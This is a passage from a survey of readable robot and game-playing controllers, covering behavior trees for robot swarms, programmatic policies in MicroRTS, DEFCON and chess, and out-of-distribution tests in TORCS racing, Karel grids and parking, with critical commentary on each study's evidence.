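The modules came from earlier methods that built state machines, and their behaviors have no natural end. A robot that explores at random never finishes exploring, so the behavior always returns Running. In an ordinary sequence or fallback, a child that always returns Running blocks everything to its right. Maple therefore has to use one fixed pattern, in which each behavior sits behind a condition that ends it. The usual foraging strategy looks like this:

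```
Sequence with memory
├── Fallback
│   ├── Black floor?
│   └── Explore
└── Fallback
    ├── White floor?
    └── Approach light
```

While the robot is on gray floor, *Black floor?* returns Failure and the first fallback runs *Explore*. When the robot reaches a black circle, the condition returns Success and the root moves to the second fallback, which runs *Approach light* until the floor is white. Then the tree starts over. The root needs memory because otherwise it would recheck the first fallback on every tick, and the robot would go back to exploring as soon as it left the black circle. The same kind of memory kept the patrol robot from rechecking its battery.

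In this pattern, only one condition can end a behavior, whereas Chocolate allows up to four. A good forager needs two ways to stop exploring, because it should head for the nest when it finds food and turn back when it enters the nest without any. Three of Chocolate's ten foraging controllers used this strategy, which Maple's trees can't express.

Ligot and colleagues also varied the budget from 500 to 200,000 runs and compared 20 controllers per method at each budget, this time only in simulation. With 5,000 runs, Maple was significantly better at foraging, and Chocolate did no better than robots that wandered at random. Chocolate overtook Maple only at 200,000 runs, when its state machines used the better strategy. In aggregation, Maple led at 1,000 and 5,000 runs, and the two were level from 10,000 on. Even the best median result left 7 of the 20 robots off the chosen circle. Maple's early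 lead probably comes from the smaller search space of its trees, which helps when simulation time is short but excludes the better foraging strategy.

None of the five variants of the tree beat Maple in both missions. One variant could negate a condition, and Ligot and colleagues used it to write the better foraging strategy by hand. The search didn't find that strategy, because it works only if the probability in one condition is exactly 1. Another variant beat Maple in aggregation by relying on the fact that a robot stands still when no behavior runs, which the tree doesn't show. Most of this variant's trees had no *Stop* leaf, so an inspector couldn't use one to learn where the robots would gather.

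### Cedrata, with modules made for trees

*AutoMoDe-Cedrata* (Kuckling, van Pelt and Birattari, 2022) tested whether better modules would improve the trees, using seven behaviors and seven conditions written for behavior trees. For example, the behavior that gathers robots returns Success when a robot has enough neighbors and Failure when it has too few. Robots could also send each other six signals with no preset meaning. Cedrata's trees had up to three levels, four behaviors and four conditions, and the search could choose freely among sequences and fallbacks, with or without memory.

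In one mission, the robots had to gather in an area, but the only part of it they could sense was a black spot at its center. The best strategy was for robots on the spot to signal and for others to approach them. Cedrata was run ten times with each number of simulations. It never found this strategy with 20,000 or 50,000 simulations, but found it once with 100,000 and four times with 200,000. Kuckling and colleagues also replaced the racing algorithm with genetic programming and with grammatical evolution, and neither found the strategy in ten runs of 200,000 simulations. They took the settings for both from the earlier kilobot and grammatical-evolution studies, so better settings might have helped.

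Four human designers also worked on each mission for up to four hours, with the same modules and limits. They knew swarm robotics but had never used behavior trees. All of them used signals, and their trees performed about as well as Cedrata's best. In the other mission, the robots had to find a white spot and then all stop as soon as possible. Again every human designer used signals, and none of the automatic methods did. Kuckling and colleagues think that communication is hard to find step by step because sending and receiving are each useless without the other.

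Good trees therefore existed within Cedrata's limits, but the search did not find them. In supplementary experiments, Kuckling, van Pelt and Birattari (2021) also ran Maple on the stopping mission, where it had no signals to use. Its robots explored until they saw enough neighbors, then stopped, and they did better than Cedrata's. Cedrata had all the modules for this strategy too, so its more expressive tree had made the search worse.

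The freer structure also made the trees harder to read. Every automatic method produced trees with many modules that no tick could reach, and these survived from one round of the search to the next, like the introns of genetic programming. The search used part of its budget to tune them. Kuckling and colleagues take the human designers' success as a sign that behavior trees are intuitive to design with. That is plausible, but the designers also had a visual editor and could watch simulations, and no second group worked with state machines for comparison.

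Cedrata has not been shown to work on physical robots. Kuckling and colleagues tested the controllers in "pseudo-reality", a second simulation with different noise, and performance fell only slightly. But among the sensors and motors that Cedrata uses, the noise level differed only for the wheels (0.15 instead of 0.05) and the sensor for other robots (0.90 instead of 0.85). The result still helps with the confound in the Maple experiment, because the drop was also small for the two evolutionary versions of Cedrata. This suggests that evolution doesn't make controllers fragile when it works with modules.

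### Nine ways to evolve a network

EvoStick is a very basic method, so a more advanced one might have produced sturdier networks. Hasselmann, Ligot and colleagues (2021), in *Empirical assessment and comparison of neuro-evolutionary methods for the automatic off-line design*, tested this possibility in *Nature Communications*. They compared nine methods, counting EvoStick and several versions of three better-known algorithms:

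- CMA-ES keeps a statistical description of the promising region of weights and updates it each generation.
- xNES is closely related but derives all its updates from a single principle.
- NEAT evolves the connections of the network as well as the weights, and some versions can produce networks with memory.

Each method produced ten networks for each of five missions, including foraging, gathering in a shelter and passing through a gate in the right direction, with 200,000 simulation runs per network. The team also tested all 450 networks on 20 real e-pucks. The comparison included Chocolate and a random walk, in which robots drive straight and turn by a random amount at obstacles.

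In simulation, the networks generally did about as well as Chocolate, sometimes better, and all nine methods clearly beat the random walk. On the real robots, all nine did significantly worse than Chocolate and only marginally better than the random walk, and the differences among them disappeared. All the methods used simulated sensor noise and varied starting positions during training, the standard precautions against the reality gap.

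The random walk performed about the same in simulation and in reality, so the simulator can't have been badly wrong in general. But it got some details wrong that mattered to the networks. Simulated robots slid along walls and past each other, while real ones got stuck and formed clusters. The simulated robots were also identical, so they could circle together neatly. Real e-pucks differ slightly in their sensors and motors, and some of their circles were squashed.

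Hasselmann and colleagues see this as further support for the bias-variance account, and they recommend limiting what a network can learn, for instance by stopping evolution early. But some of the networks had a hidden layer and about 350 weights, seven times as many as EvoStick's, and they did no worse on the robots. If the sheer number of possible controllers caused the overfitting, the larger networks should have done worse. Perhaps they couldn't, since all the networks already performed close to the random walk. But the problem may also be that the networks control the wheels directly, whatever their size.

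The study partly answers a question left open by the Maple experiment, because it shows that changing the evolutionary algorithm doesn't fix the networks' problems. It tested no behavior trees and no networks trained by gradient descent, and its robots worked in a closed arena that the simulator copied closely. *Designing robot swarms* (Garzón Ramos and Hauert, 2024) points out that most automatic design methods still treat the swarm as a closed system, whereas real deployments will involve people, animals and other machines.

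### Networks inside modules, and networks that transfer

Two methods from the same laboratory put neural networks inside a state machine, and they help to show whether people have to write the modules. Ligot, Hasselmann and Birattari (2019), in *AutoMoDe-Arlequin*, evolved a set of networks once, for no particular mission, and used them as the states. They compared this method with Chocolate and EvoStick on real robots and called the results promising but preliminary. Nata (Hasselmann, Ligot and Birattari, 2023) also generates the conditions for switching between states automatically. An inspector could still read when such a controller switches, but would have to test each learned state to find out how it behaves.

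In *Modular Reinforcement Learning for Cooperative Swarms* (2026), robots follow a fixed foraging routine, and learning only affects what they do when another robot comes within four centimeters. The routine stays readable and the learned part has a narrow role, but the tests were in simulation, so they don't show whether the approach works on physical robots.

*Robots that learn to evaluate models of collective behavior* (2026) supports the overfitting account. Researchers trained policies for a robotic guppy on four computer models of fish behavior, then put the robot in a tank with live fish. They measured the shift in the distribution of goals reached between settings. The shift was at most 1.22 when a policy was tested on the model it had trained on, and between 7.9 and 47.5 when it was tested on one of the others. With real fish, the policy trained on a convolutional-network model had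 the smallest shift, at 7.8. The policies had clearly adapted to their own simulator. The spread between them also suggests that a better simulator can reduce the shift without restricting the policy.

Some researchers still choose between evolutionary algorithms on the basis of simulations. Díez and Aznar (2026), in *Visual Swarm Navigation via Deep Reinforcement Learning and Evolutionary Hybrid Design*, trained a compact camera-based network by reinforcement learning and then refined it by evolution. In simulation, robots visited 36% more regions with their preferred algorithm than with CMA-ES. They cite Hasselmann and colleagues as having validated CMA-ES on physical robots, but in that study's physical tests, CMA-ES barely beat a random walk and the differences between algorithms disappeared. The 36% lead could also disappear on physical robots.

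*Generative adversarial imitation learning for robot swarms* (Kraus and Kuckling, 2026) provides the best evidence that neural networks can transfer from simulation to real robots. Its networks have two hidden layers of 64 units, with over 4,000 weights between those layers alone. Each network learned to imitate demonstrations rather than maximize a score, with the aim of producing swarm behavior that a second network couldn't tell apart from them. The demonstrations came from either a person or an already trained policy. On real TurtleBot 4 robots, the behaviors remained recognizable and performance was comparable to simulation. This counts against the idea that large networks inevitably overfit their simulator.

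However, the test was easier than the e-puck experiments. It used only three robots and six basic missions, such as standing still, spreading out and foraging between two marked zones. A handwritten protection layer also overrode the network whenever a robot was about to collide, and turned the robot until its path was clear. Collisions and clustering along the walls were among the main reasons the evolved networks failed on the e-pucks, so this layer may account for part of the success.

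## Strategy, platform and board games: readable strategies against strong opponents

Games have no reality gap, because an agent can train in the same software it will later play in. But a policy that beats every opponent it trained against may still lose to a new one, so a win rate means little unless we know which opponents the agent trained against.

### Evolved trees for DEFCON and Mario

Game studios used behavior trees to control characters in the shooter *Halo 2* and the life simulation *Spore*. In *Evolving Behaviour Trees for the Commercial Game DEFCON*, Lim, Baumgarten and Colton (2010) tried to evolve trees that could play a whole commercial game. In DEFCON, a strategy game about nuclear war, each player positions missile silos, radar stations and fleets, then attacks. By default, players gain two points for every million enemy inhabitants killed and lose one for every million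 of their own.

The team evolved four behaviors separately, each with its own fitness function:

- **Silo positions:** enemy aircraft and missiles shot down.
- **Radar positions:** enemy ships detected.
- **Fleets:** an average of enemy buildings found, buildings destroyed and units destroyed.
- **Timing of attacks:** the difference between the final scores.

Each population had 100 trees and ran for 80 to 250 generations. The best tree for each behavior then became part of a single player. The opponent during both evolution and the final test was the game's own bot, a state machine that goes through five states in a fixed order.

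Before evolution, when the trees made their choices at random, the player won about 3% of 200 games. The evolved player won 55%, which was not significantly different from 50%. An earlier bot by Baumgarten, which drew its plans from recorded matches, beat the same opponent about 70% of the time in certain configurations, but it had access to the game's source code. Every game in the 2010 experiment pitted Africa against South America, and Lim and colleagues acknowledge that the trees may have overfitted to their one opponent.

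The trees are easy to read, but reading them reveals little about why a strategy works. A typical leaf places a fleet of three carriers and three battleships at longitude 24.0 and latitude 31.9, without indicating why that is a good spot. Lim and colleagues used game statistics to explain how the silo positions had improved. Over the generations, the silos shot down more missiles and bombers but no more fighters, so the team believes the silos had moved out of the fighters' range. Nobody outside the team read the trees as part of the study.

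Perez-Liebana and Nicolau (2018), in *Evolving behaviour tree structures using grammatical evolution*, evolved trees for the Mario AI Benchmark, a platform game. They report that a single tree could balance finding a path through the level with reacting quickly to hazards. They also argue that both designers and programmers can understand and extend behavior trees, because broad behaviors sit near the root and technical details near the leaves. A person would arrange a tree this way, but evolution does not favor this arrangement unless the grammar enforces it, and the claim about readability still needs to be tested with designers.

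Winning isn't always the goal in commercial games. *EvolvingBehavior* (2022) describes a tool that evolves behavior trees for game characters. When the researchers tested it on zombies in a survival game, the evolved trees resembled the ones the researchers had written by hand more closely than random trees did. This suggests that evolution can approximate a design someone already has in mind, but again the researchers supplied the design and judged the results.

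### Searching for a program by playing earlier ones

MicroRTS, a small grid-based strategy game for research, allows a more direct comparison because scripts, synthesized programs and neural networks have all competed in it. *The First MicroRTS Artificial Intelligence Competition* (Ontañón, Barriga and colleagues, 2018) explains that the competition focuses on the research problems of strategy games without the engineering that a game like StarCraft demands. Workers gather resources and construct buildings, and barracks produce three kinds of soldiers. Heavy units tend to beat light ones, light units beat ranged ones, and ranged units beat heavy ones.

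*Searching for Programmatic Policies in Semantic Spaces* (2024) uses a language made for the game, Microlanguage, which has loops over a player's units and ready-made functions such as harvesting. A simplified program in this style could look like this:

```
for each of my units u:
    if u is a base:        train workers, up to 3
    if u is a worker:      build a barracks if there is none, else harvest
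    if u is a barracks:    train light units
    if u is a light unit:  attack the closest enemy
```

The strategy is easy to read, but the harvesting function hides the details of how a worker finds its way, as a leaf of a behavior tree can.

To search for good programs, a computer needs opponents to test them on. Iterated best response starts with an arbitrary program, searches for one that beats it, then searches for one that beats the second, and so on. This can go in circles. If the first program trains heavy units, the second may train ranged units, the third light units and the fourth heavy units again. Other methods score each candidate *p* against a weighted mix of earlier programs *p*ᵢ:

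score(p) = Σ wᵢ · V(p, pᵢ)

V is the average result, with 1 for a win, 0.5 for a draw and 0 for a loss. Iterated best response puts all the weight on the latest program, while fictitious play spreads it equally over all of them. Double oracle chooses the weights so that none of the earlier programs beats the mix on average. In the example, another light-only program would draw with the light army, beat the ranged one and lose to the heavy one, so under fictitious play it would score only 0.5. A program that checked the enemy's army before choosing its own could score higher, and the search would then favor it.

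The choice of opponents also affects how easily the search can improve a program by small changes. An opponent that every candidate beats, or that none can beat, doesn't help distinguish the candidates. *Choosing Well Your Opponents* (Moraes, Aleixo and colleagues, 2023) therefore introduces Local Learner (2L), which uses information from earlier searches to select a set of helpful opponents. In three games, 2L was never worse than the other three methods and often far better. Its programs also had the highest win rate in a simulated MicroRTS competition that included the two most recent winners of the real one.

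### Scripts and networks in the MicroRTS competitions

Scripts dominated the early competitions. POLightRush, a simple script that attacks with light units, won in 2017, and the more elaborate scripts CoacAI and Mayari won in 2020 and 2021. A separate track hid part of the map from the players. According to *microPhantom* (2020), POAdaptive, a bot with a constraint-programming model, won that track in 2018 and 2019.

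In *Gym-μRTS*, Huang, Ontañón and colleagues (2021) trained the first strong neural agent on one machine for about 60 hours. It could defeat every past competition bot they tested, but only on a single map. *A Competition Winning Deep Reinforcement Learning Agent in microRTS* (Goodfriend, 2024) describes RAISocketAI, the neural agent that won the 2023 competition. It used seven networks for different maps and took 70 GPU-days to train. The other ten entries were nine handwritten programs and a synthesized one. Every agent played every other on eight maps known in advance and had 100 milliseconds for each turn. The organizers also entered older bots and their own 2L programs as baselines, which were not eligible to win.

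| Agent | Form | Overall win rate | RAISocketAI's win rate against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mayari (baseline) | Handwritten script | 82% | 65% |
| 2L (baseline) | Synthesized program | 76% | 60% |
| RAISocketAI (winner) | Neural networks | 72% | – |
| ObiBotKenobi (second place) | Handwritten script | 66% | 51% |
| POLightRush (baseline) | Handwritten script | 55% | 68% |

RAISocketAI beat Mayari and 2L in direct play, but those two had higher overall win rates because they were more reliable against weaker opponents. On the largest map, RAISocketAI never beat Mayari, 2L or even POLightRush. Games there lasted about 3,500 steps, compared with 925 on the next largest map, and building up an army before attacking seemed to be an advantage. Goodfriend's networks struggled to learn this strategy, which a programmer can write directly into a script.

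RAISocketAI probably also lost games because of the time limit, since it skipped a turn whenever its networks took too long. On one small map, it won at least 98% of its games in three batches but only 5% and 28% in the other two, which suggests that some of the servers were slow. Leaving out all such batches would raise its average from 74% to 84%. This adjustment favors RAISocketAI, because it drops only the batches that went badly for it and leaves its rivals' scores unchanged. Still, a script that needs little computation has an advantage under such rules. In 2025, the MicroRTS AI Competition added an informal track that better accommodates slower techniques.

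After the competition, Goodfriend trained another network to imitate Mayari, a readable script. On the largest map, this network beat Mayari in 40% of games and CoacAI in 20%. Further reinforcement learning for wins raised its win rate over all maps from 71% to 88%, but erased the part of a long-term strategy that it had learned from the script. On the largest map, it then beat Mayari in only 5% of games and CoacAI in none.

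The 2024 winner, TMA, was again a script. *Constrained Command-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning with Bandit Strategy Selection in Real-Time Strategy Games* (Leenders, Lindelauf and colleagues, 2026) describes how it works. At every step, TMA makes two yes-or-no decisions to choose one of four handwritten scripts, which cover attack or defense with workers or soldiers. It then sets details such as the number of harvesting workers and which soldiers to produce.

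Leenders and colleagues also provide the most recent win rates. They trained two neural agents, an ordinary one and one that also follows commands, and tested both on a single 16-by-16 map. The ordinary agent won all 100 games against TMA, and the command-following agent won 95. Both won at least 98% against Mayari and CoacAI, but they had trained on this map and against all three scripts. Against ObiBotKenobi, which was not used in training, the ordinary agent won only 55% and the command-following agent 97%. RAISocketAI remained the strongest opponent. The ordinary agent won 1% of decided games against it, and the command-following agent won 34%.

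On this map, using the readable form now clearly makes an agent weaker. The result may not extend to larger maps, since RAISocketAI had already won nearly all its games on this map in the 2023 competition. Each of the two new agents also comes from a single training run.

The paper is also a rare case of outsiders reading game policies. Leenders and colleagues summarize how several rival scripts make decisions, working from the released code for Aggrobot and ObiBotKenobi. For RAISocketAI, they describe only how its networks are built and trained. Some of the scripts would also be hard to predict by hand. ObiBotKenobi, for example, scores each unit's possible actions and checks them for conflicts, so a reader would have to do a lot of arithmetic to know its next move.

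### Commands that a network appears to obey

The commanded agent of Leenders and colleagues combines a network with a readable layer. A separate program, the strategist, chooses one command for each of four topics, which are the economy, the makeup of the army, the army's posture and the use of workers. The 16 commands include *HEAVY*, a request for heavy units, and *OFFENSE*, an order for the army to attack. The network controls the individual units. Training rewarded it for both playing well and fulfilling the commands, with a target success rate of 80% for each command. By the end of training, all 16 success rates were between 75% and 100%.

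These success rates don't by themselves show that the commands change the network's behavior. Leenders and colleagues tested this by freezing the network and comparing games in which they changed one command at the same point. Under *HEAVY*, all new soldiers were heavy units, compared with none under the reference command. Against CoacAI, switching from *LIGHT* to *HEAVY* turned eight wins out of eight into eight losses. But *OFFENSE* didn't move the army forward at all, even though its success rate in training was 79%. The strategist could issue it only after an army existed, mostly in situations where the army would have met the criterion anyway.

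The strategist's log is misleading for the same reason. The posture command stayed at *DEFENSE* in all 1,200 test games against the twelve opponents, but changing it would have made little difference, so the log doesn't show that the agent had a defensive strategy. The "go to food" skill in Montague and colleagues' evolved trees had a similarly unreliable label, but a reader could at least open that leaf and read the tree inside it. When the commands go to a network instead, an auditor has to run paired tests like these for every command.

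The readable layer also added little to the agent's strength. A fixed set of commands for each opponent did about as well as the strategist's choices. Leenders and colleagues attribute the gain over the ordinary agent to how the network was trained, given a good set of commands.

### Chess rules learned from beginners

Chess engines such as Stockfish play much better than any person, but they examine far too many positions for anyone to follow. Human players learn short patterns called tactics, such as the fork, in which one piece attacks two others at once.

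Krishnan, Potts and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Explainable Representations of Complex Game-playing Strategies*, tried to learn such patterns as logic rules. Each rule lists conditions on a position and proposes a move when they hold. Their example, a fork rule, proposes a move if the moved piece would then attack opposing pieces on two different squares. The rule is easy to understand, but its conditions alone would also allow a fork by a queen that the opponent can capture. The team wrote this example from the chess literature to illustrate the format, so it gives little evidence of how readable the learned rules are.

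To learn rules, they used inductive logic programming. The program receives a vocabulary of chess facts, positions with moves that the target players made, and positions with moves that they did not make. It then looks for rules that fit as many of the first group and as few of the second as possible. The training data were 1,297 moves from beginners' online games, and the test used another 100. One measure, coverage, is the share of positions in which a rule applies. Another, divergence, is the average distance between the rule's move and the beginner's:

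D = (1/|A|) Σ₍ₛ,ₐ₎ Σ_b σ(b | s) · d(s, a, b)

A is the set of test positions where the rule applies, each paired with the beginner's move *a*. σ(b | s) is the probability that the rule chooses move *b* in position *s*, and *d* is the distance between the two moves according to a chess engine.

With Stockfish 14 as the engine, the learned rules came closer to the beginners' moves than random play did. Random play is a weak baseline, since many random chess moves are blunders that even a beginner would avoid. A rule can also have a low divergence without choosing the same move as the beginner. Because the rules imitate beginners and propose no move when their conditions aren't met, the experiment can't measure how much playing strength a chess program would have to lose to be readable.

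Krishnan and colleagues want players to learn from such rules, and they point out that research on game strategies has paid much more attention to learning algorithms than to whether players understand the strategies. Their experiment didn't include any players, and they leave to future work whether people can understand the learned rules and play better after reading them.

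## Racing, grid worlds and parking: whether programs cope better with new conditions

Besides unfamiliar opponents, an agent may face other new conditions after training, such as a new track for a racing car, or a parked car with less room to get out than it had in training. Between 2018 and 2021, three influential studies reported that programs kept working in such out-of-distribution tests while neural networks mostly failed. Researchers have since repeated these experiments with networks trained a little differently, and most of the gap disappeared.

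### A racing program that imitates a neural driver

In the racing study, *Programmatically Interpretable Reinforcement Learning*, Verma, Murali and colleagues (2018) wanted a readable program that could drive a car in TORCS, an open-source racing simulator. They used its practice mode, which leaves out strategy such as pit stops. The agent reads 29 sensors and controls acceleration and steering. Searching for a program by reward alone worked badly because a small change to a program can turn a clean lap into a crash. They therefore first trained a neural driver by reinforcement learning and used it to guide the search, a method they named neurally directed program search (NDPS).

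NDPS only considers programs that fit a sketch, an outline that a person writes in advance. Here the sketch allowed if-statements that choose between PID controllers. A PID controller is a standard engineering formula for correcting an error, the gap between a sensor reading and its target. It adds up three terms, which depend on the current error, the sum of recent errors and how fast the reading is changing. The search then takes four steps:

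1. The network drives a lap while NDPS records its sensor readings and actions.
2. NDPS generates a pool of short programs, tunes their numbers to imitate the recorded actions, and keeps the program that earns the most reward on the track.
3. It creates variants of this program, tunes those too, and picks the one closest to the network.
4. The chosen program drives a lap. NDPS runs the network on the readings from that lap, adds the network's actions to the record, and goes back to step 3 until the reward stops rising.

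In step 3, the distance between a program *e* and the network *N* is the total difference between their actions over all recorded histories *h*:

d(e, N) = Σₕ ‖e(h) − N(h)‖

Step 4 matters because a program that drifts toward a wall gets readings the network never had on its own lap. When Verma and colleagues left this step out, the search reached its 12-hour limit without finding a program that could finish a race.

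This is the acceleration program that NDPS found on Aalborg, the harder of the two training tracks, in simpler notation:

```
if the car is within 0.001 of the center line:  target = 0.44
else:                                           target = 0.40

acceleration = 3.97  * (target - rpm)
             + 0.01  * (sum of target - rpm over the last 5 readings)
             + 48.79 * (previous rpm - rpm)
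```

The original has a complete PID formula in each branch, but the two formulas differ only in the target for the engine speed, *rpm*. If the car is off the center line and the engine speed has been steady at 0.30, the formula gives 0.397 + 0.005 + 0, or about 0.40, and the car accelerates. If the engine speed then rises to 0.31 in a single step, the last term becomes −0.49 and the total drops to about −0.13, so the car stops accelerating. The large last coefficient keeps the driving gentle.

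The switch is harder to interpret. Positions run from −1 at one edge of the track to 1 at the other, so on a track 10 meters wide, 0.001 is half a centimeter. The car may go slightly faster once it has settled on a straight, since any bend would push it more than half a centimeter off center. A reader would have to run the program to find out how often this happens.

It is easier to see that the program uses no information about the road ahead. The acceleration formula uses only the engine speed and the car's position across the track, and the matching steering formula uses only the position. The target engine speed is therefore moderate and nearly the same everywhere, even before a bend.

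### Programs on tracks they had never seen

The programs were slower than the neural driver on the training tracks, by 13% on G-Track-1 and 45% on Aalborg, but the neural driver never finished on the unseen tracks.

| Track | Neural driver | NDPS program |
|---|---|---|
| G-Track-1 (training) | 0:54.27 | 1:01.56 |
| G-Track-2 (unseen) | crashed after 1,608 m | 1:40.57 |
| E-Road (unseen) | crashed after 1,902 m | 1:51.59 |
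| Aalborg (training) | 1:49.66 | 2:38.87 |
| Alpine 2 (unseen) | crashed after 1,688 m | 3:16.68 |
| Ruudskogen (unseen) | crashed after 3,232 m | 3:19.77 |

Verma and colleagues also simulated faults in the two sensors the programs depend on. With a 50% chance of blocked readings on G-Track-1, the network crashed after 21 meters and the program after 1,976. The program also steered much more smoothly. The standard deviation of its steering commands on that track was 0.13, compared with 0.60 for the network.

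They could also prove properties of the program, such as that its acceleration command always stays between −54.53 and 53.03 as long as the sensors return values in their normal range. This bound has little practical use, because the simulator cuts commands off at its own limits. But as far as they knew, no verification tool of the time could have proved even a bound like this for their network, which had three layers of 600 units.

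They attributed the programs' success on new tracks to the sketch, which rules out the jerky driving that a network can learn. This resembles the bias-variance explanation for the robot swarms, where prebuilt modules seemed to matter more than the form of the controller.

### Karel programs from a learned map

The second study used Karel, a simple programming language for an agent in a grid with walls. The agent has five actions, such as moving forward and picking up a marker, and five yes-or-no perceptions, such as whether the cell in front is clear. Karel programs can contain loops, unlike decision lists and decision trees.

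*Learning to Synthesize Programs as Interpretable and Generalizable Policies* (Trivedi, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) introduced LEAPS, a method that needs no neural driver to imitate. The researchers generated 50,000 random programs and used 35,000 of them to train two networks. An encoder turns a program into a point described by 256 numbers, and a decoder turns a point back into a program. Training also rewards the networks for placing programs with similar behavior near each other. This helps because programs with different text can do the same thing, such as "move, move" and "repeat twice: move".

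The result works like a map of possible programs. For each new task, LEAPS samples points on the map, decodes them into programs, and runs and scores each one. It then centers the next sample closer to the points that scored best. The networks only help with the search, and the final policy is ordinary code. *Reclaiming the Source of Programmatic Policies*, by Carvalho, Tjhia and Lelis, later compared this approach with searching the space of programs directly, which requires no learned map.

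For a task in which the agent has to climb a staircase to a marker, one search ended with this program:

```
while there is no marker here:   turn right, move
while the right side is clear:   turn left, move
```

The program is very short, but reading it isn't enough to understand how the agent climbs. On open ground, turning right and moving, repeated four times, brings the agent back to where it started. The climb therefore depends on what happens when the agent runs into a step, which a reader has to look up in the simulator's rules.

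LEAPS had the best or joint-best score in five of six tasks. Trivedi and colleagues then enlarged the staircase world from 12 by 12 cells and a maze from 8 by 8, both to 100 by 100. The LEAPS programs still earned the full score of 1.00 on both, while none of the networks scored above 0.04. A decision tree that imitated a network scored 0.00 on the staircase and 0.10 in the maze, so a readable form was not enough by itself to cope with the larger worlds.

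Trivedi and colleagues are also among the few in this field who tested whether other people could repair a learned policy. They gave three imperfect programs to non-experts with basic programming knowledge. With up to five changes, the participants raised the average score from 0.86 to 1.00 on one task, from 0.25 to 0.92 on another and from 0.47 to 0.89 on the third. One program was mostly a long run of "turn right" commands, any four of which cancel out when they occur in a row. The test was small, with three people thanked for taking part. The editing tool also showed the new score and an animation after every change, so participants could have improved a program partly by trial and error.

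### A parking maneuver with a loop

Inala, Bastani and colleagues (2020), in *Synthesizing Programmatic Policies that Inductively Generalize*, worked on tasks in which an agent has to repeat a maneuver as often as the situation requires. In their main example, a simulated car has to get out of a space between two parked cars. The tighter the space, the more often the car has to go back and forth. They learned a programmatic state machine, whose states they call modes:

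| Mode | Action | Switch |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Drive forward, steering left | To mode 2 when the gap in front is at most 0.31; to mode 3 when the car is far enough out |
| 2 | Reverse, steering right | To mode 1 when the gap behind is at most 0.33 |
| 3 | Drive forward, steering right | Stop when the car is parallel to the lane |

The car can loop through modes 1 and 2 any number of times, so the same policy should also work in a tighter space.

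Inala and colleagues trained the state machine with a method they call adaptive teaching. For each of several starting positions, a teacher uses a model of the car's physics to plan a fixed series of movements. The student is a single state machine fitted to all of these plans. The teacher then plans again, this time choosing the plan τ that maximizes

λ·R(τ) + log p(τ | π)

where R(τ) is the plan's reward, p(τ | π) is the probability that the current student π would produce it, and λ sets the balance between the two. This leads the teacher toward good plans that a small state machine can reproduce. In NDPS, by contrast, the neural driver never changes. PROPEL, a successor to NDPS from 2019, also updates its teacher. It alternates between improving a policy by gradient and fitting a new program to the improved policy.

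The distance between the parked cars was 12 to 13.5 meters in training and 11 to 12 meters in the test. The state machine succeeded in every test run, while the network did well in training but poorly in the test. Inala and colleagues then improved the maneuver by editing the state machine by hand, increasing the steering angle in mode 1 to its maximum and lowering both gap thresholds to 0.1.

The study covered eight control tasks, including two in the appendix, and the networks coped with new conditions in four of them. State machines had the clearest advantage in tasks that required repeated maneuvers.

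### Cautious networks on the same tracks

To test whether these advantages came from writing the policy as a program, Rajabpour, Aghakasiri and colleagues returned to all three domains and changed how the networks were trained. They released their paper, *Revisiting OOD Generalization in Programmatic RL* ("OOD" stands for out-of-distribution), in 2025 and published a revised version at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026.

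In TORCS, Rajabpour and colleagues suspected that the neural driver crashed because it had learned to drive too fast. Its reward increased with speed along the track and decreased when the car moved sideways or strayed from the center. A network that becomes very good at earning this reward takes each bend of its training track as fast as that bend allows, then crashes on a sharper bend. The researchers halved the weight of the speed term and left the learning algorithm unchanged.

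With the original reward, all three networks trained on each track crashed on the new tracks, as in 2018. With the cautious reward, 13 of 30 networks learned to complete G-Track-1. Of these, 76% also finished G-Track-2 and 69% finished E-Road. Only 4 of 15 networks learned to complete Aalborg, but all four also finished both of the unseen tracks used to test them.

These percentages exclude the networks that never learned their training track, which is reasonable because a developer can discard those networks without knowing anything about the new tracks. But three of the 13 successful networks crashed on G-Track-2 and four on E-Road, and a developer couldn't have told which ones would crash from their clean laps on the training track. All three NDPS programs finished on every track, so the programs kept some advantage in reliability.

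The cautious networks also had slower laps on the training tracks. Rajabpour and colleagues conjecture that NDPS and PROPEL would no longer generalize if they could find faster programs. The program shown above makes this plausible, since it was 45% slower than the neural driver on Aalborg and never uses the shape of the road to choose its speed. It probably completes new tracks because it drives slowly enough for most bends. People introduced the caution in both cases, through the program's sketch and the network's reward.

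### Fewer inputs and a smaller network

The Karel comparison had a different problem. One of the networks in the 2021 study saw the entire grid, so a larger grid changed the size of its input and Trivedi and colleagues had to retrain it from scratch. Its score of 0.00 therefore shows that it couldn't learn in a huge grid with rare rewards, not that it failed to transfer what it had learned in a small one. Another network had the same five perceptions as the programs, plus a memory. On the staircase, it scored only 0.13 even in the small grid, so it had little to transfer. Only its maze result, where its score fell from 1.00 to 0.04, is good evidence of a failure to generalize.

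Rajabpour and colleagues trained a much simpler network with 32 hidden units and no memory. It received only the agent's last action and its perceptions of the surrounding cells. The last action is necessary because some situations otherwise look identical. On the staircase, for instance, an agent going up can have the same perceptions as one going down.

| Task | LEAPS program, small grid | Full-grid network, small grid | Simple network, 100 × 100 grid |
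|---|---|---|---|
| Staircase | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Maze | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Marker on every marked cell (TopOff) | 0.81 | 0.32 | 1.00 |
| Marker in each corner (FourCorner) | 0.45 | 0.29 | 1.00 |
| Marker on every cell (Harvester) | 0.45 | 0.90 | 0.04 |

In four tasks, the simple network earned the full score on the large grid in all 30 training runs. In two of those, it did better there than LEAPS had done on the small grid. The exception was Harvester, where the network had scored only 0.59 even on the small grid. Harvester's large-grid test also allowed only 10,000 steps to collect up to 10,000 markers. Each marker takes at least one step to reach and another to pick up, so even a perfect agent could have collected only about half of them.

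Restricting the inputs helps because it removes patterns that hold only in training. A network given a whole 8-by-8 maze can associate its actions with the positions of particular walls, which is useless in a larger maze. If it receives only the neighboring cells, it can learn to follow the wall on its right, which works in a maze of any size. Programs often have this restriction built in. The NDPS program, for example, uses two of its 29 sensors, while the neural driver receives all of them.

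However, the older network with memory had the same limited perceptions and still failed, so the simpler architecture must have mattered too. Rajabpour and colleagues found that such networks often failed to learn even the small tasks. For their own network, they tried 216 combinations of settings, chose the best by its training results, and trained it on every possible starting arrangement where feasible. A developer who only shrinks the network and its inputs may not get the same result.

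### Parking, where neither form is reliable

For parking, Rajabpour and colleagues trained both kinds of policy many times and tested each one from 100 starting positions.

| | State machines | Neural networks |
|---|---|---|
| Training runs | 30 | 15 |
| Average success, training spaces | 26% | 86% |
| Average success, tighter spaces | 16% | 18% |
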